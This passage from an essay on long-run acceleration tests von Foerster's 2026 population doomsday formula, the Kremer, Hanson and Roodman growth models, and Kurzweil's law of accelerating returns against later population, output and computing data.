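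Von Foerster and his two co-authors argued that people might be an exception because they can communicate. Instead of playing against one another as flies do, people can form coalitions, until in the extreme case the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at overcoming hazards, and *a* would rise with numbers instead of falling. They cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as support. Kremer's later model of population rests on a related idea.

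In symbols, they supposed that *a* is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to find from the data. The population then grows at a rate proportional to N^(1 + 1/k), which leads to infinity at a finite date. To find that date they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to be copies of others. The curve that fitted best was

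N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. In Ord's notation, the exponent r is about 2.01, so this is almost exactly the hyperbolic case with r = 2. Since 0.99 is so close to 1, anyone can get a fair approximation by dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. Whenever the time left halves, the population doubles.

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Von Foerster and his coauthors added that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors show that the fitted date became more stable as data accumulated, but not that it was accurate, because no doomsday had occurred and they measured the errors against the date from their own curve.

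The early data were also weak. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while modern estimates range from about 170 million to 300 million or more. It also gives absurd results for the distant past, as von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out. It places the first human being, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time thought the universe was only about 24 billion years old.

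### Joke, warning or forecast

The exact day, 13 November, was probably a joke. The figure 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He had trained as a magician before he became a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through his papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that humanity would "choke" to death in an early version, which was later changed to "squeezed". When *Science* sent von Foerster a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke.

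The squeezing would have come very late. The formula gives about 62 trillion people one day before the end, or one for every two square metres of land. An hour before the end, it gives about ten people per square metre.

But the paper also made a serious argument for controlling births. Followers of Malthus expected famine to stop population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would probably do so for at least three more, so deliberate birth control was the only acceptable way to limit growth. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would require cutting the birth rate by about half and keeping families to an average of slightly more than two children. They didn't explain how to achieve this, and MacEachern finds it unclear whether they had contraception or coercion in mind.

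Strictly, von Foerster and his colleagues made a conditional claim. As the paper's subtitle says, population would approach infinity *if* it grew as it had for two thousand years. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes the date as the limit of a model and not as a prophecy, which is fair to the mathematics. But von Foerster and his colleagues also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that the gap between births and deaths was widening "every minute". Those were claims about the world in 1960, and they can be checked against later population figures.

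### Three good decades

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | no finite value | 8.3 |

For thirty years the formula was never off by much more than a tenth, and it always underestimated the population. Its prediction overtook the actual population in about 1994, almost exactly halfway between the paper's publication and its deadline. MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts the crossing at around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994. The estimates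 are not precise enough to settle a difference of a year. The formula's error then grew very quickly, and by 2020 its prediction was more than three times the actual population.

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers during the 1970s and 1980s. But the United Nations' 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion people in 2000 was much closer to the actual figure than the formula's 6.9 billion.

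The growth rate of the world's population peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and then fell. The formula required a rate of just 1.6% in 1963, but it also required the rate to keep rising. The two rates were about equal by the mid-1970s, and in 2023 the formula required growth of 26% a year, while the actual figure was 0.9%. Because the population had at first grown faster than the formula required, the total stayed ahead for a long time and could still seem to fit the curve until the 1990s, some thirty years after the growth rate began to fall.

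Since 1980, the world has added between 0.8 and 0.9 billion people every decade, which is close to linear growth. Some news reports on the anniversary, including UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), described von Foerster's model as exponential. An exponential model would have given no date, and with steady growth of 2% a year from 1960 it would still have overshot the actual population, giving about 11 billion people by now.

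### Why births fell

Von Foerster's model combined births and deaths in a single quantity, *a*, which hid why population growth was speeding up. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, population had been growing faster mainly because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents had decided to have more. Growth of this kind has a ceiling, because deaths cannot fall below zero. In 1960 there were roughly 36 births a year for every thousand people, so even if nobody had died, the population could have grown by only 3.6% a year. The formula passes that rate in 1999. To stay on the curve any longer, people would have needed to have more children per head than in 1960, and then many more.

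Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) gives five causes that demographers commonly cite: family planning, women's education, contraception, the move to cities and lower child mortality. Women who study and build careers tend to have children later, contraception lets couples have the number they want, and a child costs more to raise in a city than on a farm. Lower child mortality matters most for judging the model. Parents have extra children when they expect some to die, and they no longer need to when nearly all survive.

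Lower child mortality therefore raised population growth at first, because deaths fell while families stayed large, and lowered it a generation or so later, when families shrank. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Von Foerster's data came almost entirely from before births had fallen in most of the world. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, said that the paper's picture was correct just when it stopped being correct, and that nobody could have known this at the time.

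That excuses the authors for missing the turn in population growth, but not for their confidence that the trend would continue. Births had already fallen in much of Europe and North America before the Second World War, despite rising wealth and better technology. The authors' theory implied that greater cooperation would lead to ever faster growth, yet some of the most urban and best-connected societies in the world had small families. The postwar baby boom made this evidence easier to overlook.

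### What the critics got right

In March 1961 *Science* published critical letters about the forecast, with a reply from von Foerster and his co-authors, as *Doomsday* by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961). Critics called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", while von Foerster and his co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal the following year that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was too hasty, because the population was then above the curve and growing faster than the formula required.

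Demographers also objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby. This proved that the curve must fail eventually, but not when. Doubling takes about half of the time left until doomsday, so the formula's doubling time would not fall to nine months until the spring of 2025. By then the formula had already been wrong for three decades. To find out when it would fail, the critics needed to study why people have children.

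### 13 November 2026

The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, the population the formula gave for 2004. The margin of error extends another five and a half years, to 2032, but for the singularity to arrive by then, the population would already have to be growing by about 18% a year. United Nations projections instead show it peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly declining.

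In Vienna, von Foerster's birthplace, researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" on whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). There is little sign that von Foerster's paper influenced how many children people had, although births have fallen by about as much as it proposed. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and families average a little over two children. Fear of overpopulation did help to fund family-planning programmes in many poor countries, but births also fell steeply in Brazil, which had no national programme of that kind. People used the paper for other purposes. The Week reports that in 1963 a chemical-industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use more pesticides.

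The essayist Scott Alexander drew a different conclusion in *1960* (2019), arguing that the fall in population growth had cancelled a singularity that was really under way. In his view, the loop between population and technology broke when families stopped using their gains to have more children. He suggested that AI might restart the loop by letting people use money to create researchers directly, so that the number of researchers would no longer depend on how many children people choose to have. But von Foerster's curve cannot show that this new loop would work, because his data come from a loop that depended on births.

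## The Industrial Revolution and the long record of economic growth

By the 1960s, when world population growth stopped speeding up, output per person in the richest countries had been rising for more than a century, at a pace no earlier society had kept up for so long. This change, the Industrial Revolution, is the best example of an actual civilisational acceleration, so it is a natural standard for judging claims about another. Some economists also see it as part of a much longer acceleration in growth, going back to the invention of farming.

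### An acceleration that few people noticed

For thousands of years, living standards rose very little, although technology improved and populations grew. Then living standards rose dramatically in less than two centuries. Jones (1999) set out to explain this record in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which also has unusually good figures for past output. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated British output for every year from 1270 to 1870, covering England alone before 1700. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) extended the series to 1913 and fitted trend lines to output per person.

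| Period | Trend growth per person (% a year) | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 | over 1,000 years |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 83 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 257 years |
| After 1822 | 1.03 | 67 years |

Growth in output per person rose from almost nothing to about 1% a year over roughly 160 years, with more than a century of slower growth in the middle. Total output accelerated more because the population was also growing, but its trend growth peaked at only 2.3% a year, in 1857. Not everyone accepts the early figures. Gregory Clark used incomes instead of output and found that people at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no better off than their ancestors 400 years before.

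People who lived through the Industrial Revolution recognized little of the change. Malthus published his warning about population and food in 1798, just as it was ceasing to apply to his own country. Adam Smith thought Britain was following a path the Netherlands had already taken, and Wrigley (2003) agrees in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. By the 1670s only about 40% of Dutch workers were in farming, a share England reached around 1800. But the Dutch economy grew little in the eighteenth century, so anyone who used it to forecast Britain's future would have missed the growth to come.

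Statisticians later exaggerated the speed of the Industrial Revolution. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts's figures of 1985 imply a rise of only 29%, or about 0.35% a year. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, had already found that industry grew about a third more slowly than in earlier estimates. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were small parts of the economy. Steam power had little effect on overall productivity until long after its invention. Estimates of Britain's wealth in 1850 were not revised, so slower growth before then meant that the country was richer at the start. Wrigley calculates that national output in 1760 must have been about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed.

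Year-to-year swings also hid the trend. Crafts and Mills first tried a standard smoothing method that lets the trend change gradually. The swings were so large that, at the usual level of confidence, this method could not rule out zero growth even after the Industrial Revolution. They got the firmer numbers in the table by assuming that growth followed straight lines with a few breaks. They chose the break dates by eye, then checked that nearby dates fitted no better.

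A real acceleration can therefore go on for decades before anyone can prove it from national accounts.

### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors had simply assumed that larger populations are better at overcoming hazards. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) derived almost the same curve from two assumptions that economists already used.

Kremer took his first assumption from Malthus. Output depends on technology, population and land. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per head falls as the population grows. The population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. A better plough therefore raises income per head only until population growth brings it back down to that level. If landowners receive a third of output, which Kremer considered a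 generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

There is good evidence that, before industrialisation, better land and technology produced denser populations but not noticeably richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found this pattern when they compared countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. England after the Black Death fits the pattern less well. The plague killed nearly half the population, and Crafts and Mills found that output per person then stayed about 40% higher. On a simple Malthusian account, births should soon have replaced the people lost, but the population did not return to its 1340s level until the early seventeenth century.

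Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Any number of farmers can use the same method of crop rotation, for example. Since everyone can use all of the ideas, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the size of the population.

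Since technology sets the limit on population, the percentage growth rate of population must also be proportional to its size, so a population that doubles will grow at twice the rate. In Ord's notation this is r = 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster had fitted.

Kremer's figures, which go back a million years, show the population growing by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Kremer did not expect the rate to keep rising. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise, and people who are rich enough have fewer children.

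### Five regions cut off by the sea

Many causes could produce a curve that fits world population, so Kremer looked for populations of different sizes that could not share ideas. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, the rising sea covered the land bridges that had joined the continents. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island, near Tasmania, then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest.

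The regions' levels of technology followed the order he predicted. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia had only hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

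Kremer also used his equation to predict each region's population density around 1500. He chose the strength of the loop so that the prediction for the Old World would be correct.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², estimated | People per km², model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

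The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania, but the Americas had more than six times as many people as it predicts. Kremer suggested several possible reasons, including differences in the quality of land and faults in the model itself. Geography could also explain the order of the regions. The geographer Jared Diamond has stressed that large landmasses have more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, so the Old World might have led even if its people had been no more inventive in total. The comparison is good evidence that very small, isolated populations stagnate or lose skills, but much weaker evidence that growth rises in strict proportion to population size.

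### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson proposed that the world economy grows at one exponential rate for a very long time and then moves to a much faster one, rather than speeding up continuously. He fitted this pattern to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
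|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

In Hanson's fitted model, farming displaced foraging abruptly around 4900 BC, perhaps because the two competed for the same land. Industry took over gradually, since better machines also helped farmers. Hanson suggested that nobody had found the faster modes earlier because each may require an economy of a certain size or density before it can work. His curves missed the data by under 2% on average. The best hyperbola missed by 10% and went to infinity in 2004, although it had fewer adjustable parameters.

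If a new mode sped growth up by as much as earlier ones had, the world economy would double about every one to two weeks. Within six years of the first noticeable change, it would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Such a change might still be hard to recognise at first. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), Hanson imagined world growth of 6% in both 2039 and 2040. If a transition as gradual as the industrial one then began, the growth rate might rise in 2041 by no more than an ordinary fluctuation.

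He tested the method by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the following century. World output rose 37-fold. A four-mode version predicted a 35-fold rise, while the three-mode version he preferred predicted a 22-fold rise.

Hanson's dates for the next transition are less convincing. He assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, but in his preferred version this put the transition in 1976 or 1996, which had both passed when he revised the paper. He could get dates between 2067 and 2120 only by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, or by counting doublings differently. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also an extrapolation, because the world economy has never grown that fast. In his formula, industry overtakes farming in 2020, with world growth by then between 5% and 6% a year and still rising. Actual growth in the late 2010s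 was between 3% and 3.5%. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles output in days.

### Roodman's random histories

Falling birth rates broke Kremer's loop, but rising income could sustain a similar one. If people invest part of that income in research, a richer world can produce more ideas even without more people. David Roodman studied this possibility for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

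Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives an example in which labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 and the economy produces 1 unit of output. Investment then doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

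Roodman fitted a one-variable version of the loop to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, representing events such as plagues and wars, and let their effects carry forward, so each run of the model produced a different history. In some runs growth exploded thousands of years ago, and in others it had not done so by the year 5000. In the technical account, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimated that the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of output, so an economy ten times as large would grow about three and a half times as fast. This effect is weaker than Kremer's, but growth is still hyperbolic.

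Starting from 2019, Roodman's model made infinity all but certain, though he had hoped the shocks would make it merely possible. The median date was 2047, plus or minus 16 years, and other choices of data moved it to 2041 or 2060. The margin reflects only how precisely the data determine the median, not the wider spread of dates that random shocks could produce or the chance that the model is wrong.

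One of his own tests suggests that the Industrial Revolution was too sudden for the model's smooth curve, and that recent growth has been too slow. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given year and checked where the next figure fell among its predictions. If the model were right, the results should have been scattered evenly. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, and all four figures since 1990 were low.

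Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, because inventions take time to spread. Any delay, he says, rules out infinite output but not a very large increase. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, a simulated boom ended in collapse. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and might explode or implode. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion.

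### Guesses about the ancient world

All of these models depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman's measure of uncertainty allows for errors in population of 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. For dates before 10,000 BC, he and Kremer both relied on rough estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas both men also used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authors' totals seldom disagree by more than 30%, partly because the authors copied and adjusted one another's work. The economist Brad De Long, who compiled the output series that Hanson used, warned that such agreement does not make the estimates correct.

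Output is harder still to estimate. Roodman set income per person at subsistence level in 10,000 BC and filled the gaps between later estimates by assuming that it rose and fell with population. As a result, it falls in his series between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined these sources along with newer archaeological data. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He judged that a one-off transition fits the data at least as well. The most reliable data were, if anything, slightly inconsistent with a smooth hyperbola.

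The older trend is sensitive to uncertain population estimates. On Kremer's figures, population grew faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, which is within the range of modern estimates, growth was about 0.042% a year before that date and 0.034% after it, so the acceleration disappears.

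Defenders of the smooth curve had two good replies in the discussion that followed. Roodman argued that Garfinkel had tested too strict a claim, because growth can lead to infinity if the growth rate rises at all with the size of the economy, even if it doesn't rise in proportion. Another commenter pointed out that a series of separate jumps requires more adjustable numbers than one curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He also noted that growth has sped up fairly gradually since 1500, the period with the most reliable data.

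Roodman also showed that making all the ancient figures larger or smaller moves his median date by only a few years. But this test shifts them all in the same direction, and errors in opposite directions, as in the example above, could change the shape of the curve. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating pattern in his own forecasts about AI, called the pattern a reasonable but ambiguous fit. That is fair for the whole record, but most of the support comes from the last five centuries, and a single transition spread over several generations would look much like the accelerating pattern.

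### Slower growth since the 1970s

Recent growth has not followed the curve. Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in Western Europe grew by about 4% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by less than 2% over the next 25 years. In Japan the rate fell from about 8% to a little over 2%. Much of the earlier growth came from rebuilding after the war and adopting American methods, which countries can do only once. The United States had less catching up to do, so its record gives a better idea of what new technology can achieve. Its output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, even though railways, electricity and computers arrived in that time.

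World economic growth has slowed as well. *Hyperbolic growth* quotes an argument that it fell from about 6% in 1965 to about 3.5% more recently, and that such a long slowdown may be unprecedented. That would suggest the fastest growth is already behind us. Britain's history is a reason for caution, because growth per person there fell by two-thirds after 1707, stayed low for 115 years, and then rose higher than before.

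Jones had proposed a change to Kremer's model that would explain the slowdown. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, a population of constant size improves technology by a smaller percentage each year. Keeping that percentage steady requires a growing number of researchers, so the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast the population grows, not on its size. Since population growth has been falling for sixty years, this version predicts slower growth. Kremer showed that it fits the ancient figures about as well as his own model does, so those figures are consistent with opposite forecasts.

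### Two changes in twelve thousand years

The long record shows that growth of 2% or 3% a year is not a law of nature. Even allowing for large errors, population grew many times faster after the spread of farming than before it, and output per person in Britain has grown roughly thirty times faster since 1822 than before 1663. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that this history justifies giving explosive growth some probability, even for someone who trusts none of the models.

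The probability of another great acceleration depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of the economy. Two accelerations in about 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% in any given century. Hanson counted doublings, and by that measure another acceleration may already be overdue. History does not show which unit is right, just as it did not show that years were the right unit for Henry Adams's phases.

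Two cases are also too few to establish a law, especially as they had different causes. Farming depended on a milder climate and on plants and animals that people could domesticate. Jones found that the most important change behind the Industrial Revolution was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, thanks to better property rights. A third acceleration would need its own cause. AI might be one, but finding out will require studying what AI can do, because growth figures from before it existed cannot answer the question.

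## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil believed that technology itself was a cause of acceleration. In the 1970s he noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to plot how quickly electronics and communications were improving. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he turned these plots into a general "law of accelerating returns", which he developed in a 2001 essay and in his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used the law to support his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, dates that people still argue about.

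### How the law works

In 1999 Kurzweil stated the law broadly, claiming that the rate of change in evolutionary processes, among which he counted technology, tends to increase exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described the mechanism. Each stage supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further. Any single method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. People then turn to a different method, which follows its own S-curve. A method reaching its limits is therefore evidence against the law only if no other method replaces it.

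Kurzweil measured the result in years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He estimated that the rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 such years. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the next 25 years would bring a century of it, and although those years are over, his prediction cannot be checked.

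Kurzweil did not expect anything to become infinite in a finite world. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he preferred a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially but whose value is finite at every date. The book's epilogue allows one speculative exception, that future minds could pass every finite limit by colonising other universes.

### Five kinds of computer

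Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. These machines used five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but speed per dollar improved across all five. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Kurzweil's line bent upward, so speed per dollar was doubling in less and less time.

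Later prices allow a test of Kurzweil's law. In a *Spectator* review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Honigmann reported that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion at the time of the review. That is a 4,000-fold improvement, or about twelve doublings in nineteen years.

| Period | Time for computing power per dollar to double |
|---|---|
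| 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Around 2001 | 1 year |
| 2005–2024 | about 1.6 years |

Yearly doubling would have multiplied computing power per dollar more than 500,000 times, and Kurzweil expected the doublings to come even faster. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines gives about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2024, roughly his estimate for a human brain. The actual figure was nearly 500 times lower, a delay of about fourteen years at the recent pace. AI chips can do more operations with less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap but does not close it. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, as he predicted, but the growth stopped accelerating.

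Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow. This change has not happened in the form he described. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but processors are still silicon integrated circuits. Much of the recent gain in computing power came from graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations at once.

Kurzweil's reasoning did very well on the human genome. In 1990 sceptics pointed out that a year's work had covered only a ten-thousandth of it. At a constant speed the job would have taken 10,000 years, but only a little over thirteen if the speed doubled every year. In 2003, thirteen years after it began, the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished, although some hard-to-read stretches remained unsequenced until 2022.

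### A chart that ends in the present

The 2005 book also charts milestones going back to the origin of life. For each milestone, Kurzweil plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

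On a chart of this kind, such a line represents hyperbolic rather than exponential growth. The wait for each new milestone is a roughly fixed fraction of the time left until the present, so the milestones get closer together without limit as they approach today. The growth reaches infinity at whatever date the chart-maker calls "the present".

Selective memory can produce the same line. Suppose a historian lists events from 2,700, 900, 300, 100 and 33 years ago, because recent events seem to deserve more room. The time from each event to the next is then two-thirds of the time from that event to the present, so the points fall on a straight line. A historian with the same habit in 1900 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that history may appear to converge because people devote about as much memory to the last few decades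 as to whole centuries before them.

Kurzweil answered that the line does not depend on his choices. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern. Combining lists removes the compilers' individual quirks but not a bias they all share. The compilers also had to decide what counts as one event. The Cambrian explosion, in which the main animal body plans appeared over tens of millions of years, is one point, and so is the personal computer.

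Better memory of recent events cannot explain all of the acceleration. Population grew faster after the adoption of farming, and income per head grew faster after industrialisation, and neither measure depends on a list of milestones. But Kurzweil's milestone chart adds little to that evidence, and it gives no reason to expect the singularity in 2045 in particular.

The physicist Theodore Modis supplied some of the data by reducing thirteen lists to 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil reprinted them, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from them. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis read them as an S-curve on which the rate of change peaked around 1990. Twenty years later, he checked both readings in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The accelerating trend required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he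 saw none. On that trend, the gaps between milestones would have shrunk to zero by about 2020. The S-curve put the next milestone around 2033.

This apparent refutation depends on Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone. Someone who counted the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models, would find three milestones close to schedule. Without a rule for choosing events, believers and critics can both get the result they expect.

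### Where is the ceiling?

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued more generally that the trends Kurzweil relied on would flatten long before they could transform the world. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, so the curve looks exponential early on and then levels off. An observer could tell a logistic from an exponential roughly when the quantity reaches 13% of its ceiling, where an exponential that started out along the same path would be about 15% too high. By then, the quantity can grow less than eightfold before reaching its ceiling.

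Kurzweil had conceded that every method follows an S-curve and that computing as a whole must have a limit, but he placed that limit beyond this century. Modis replied that a chain of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. So they agreed that there was a ceiling but disagreed about its height, which is hard to estimate from the early part of a curve. For example, Modis fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900 and found it well on its way to levelling off, but another, fitted to population since the time of Christ, had a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people.

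His forecasts failed for the same reason. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold. His latest data point was an Intel chip due in 2012, which had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion, about thirty times as many. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a temporary ceiling of 33% within ten years, but well over half were online by 2022. His first example of an S-curve was American oil production, but shale drilling has since raised it to record levels, and Kurzweil's law describes just this kind of renewed growth through a new method.

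Modis and Kurzweil were both wrong about American economic growth. Modis thought it would progressively slow from 2013, and Kurzweil expected it to speed up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* shows that between 2002 and 2024 growth stayed near its trend and exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle".

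### Cheap computing in an expensive world

The economist John Quiggin had offered a possible explanation nineteen years earlier. His *Singularity draft review* (2005), written for the blog Crooked Timber, accepted that computers would keep improving and asked how much this would change everything else. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, and eventually add nothing to growth. Or digital methods might replace older ones in one industry after another, and each industry would then improve at the speed of computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where he estimated technical progress at 4% or 5% a year for decades and about 70% a year from around 1990.

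Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more, and computing takes a larger share of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less and the share shrinks. Over many halvings, computing would take over the economy in the first case and become a trivial part of it in the second. Steady growth of around 3% requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He guessed that the true value was slightly above one.

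Bottlenecks, such as testing drugs in patients, also limit the benefit of cheaper computing. The cost of reading DNA fell steeply after 1990, but between 1950 and 2010 the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years.

Quiggin republished his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, so his own claims deserve checking too. He was right that cheaper computers would not by themselves lift growth, and that nanotechnology, in the strict sense of building things atom by atom, was mostly hype. He was less accurate about technological progress. He reported industry plans that allowed perhaps a 100-fold increase in computing power, far below the 4,000-fold improvement per dollar that followed. He also wrote that recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill, a claim that has been harder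 to defend since the mRNA vaccines of 2020. He cited his six-week wait for Kurzweil's book to arrive by sea as a sign of how little had changed outside computing, but Amazon launched the Kindle two years later, and the book industry also began to move at the pace of computing.

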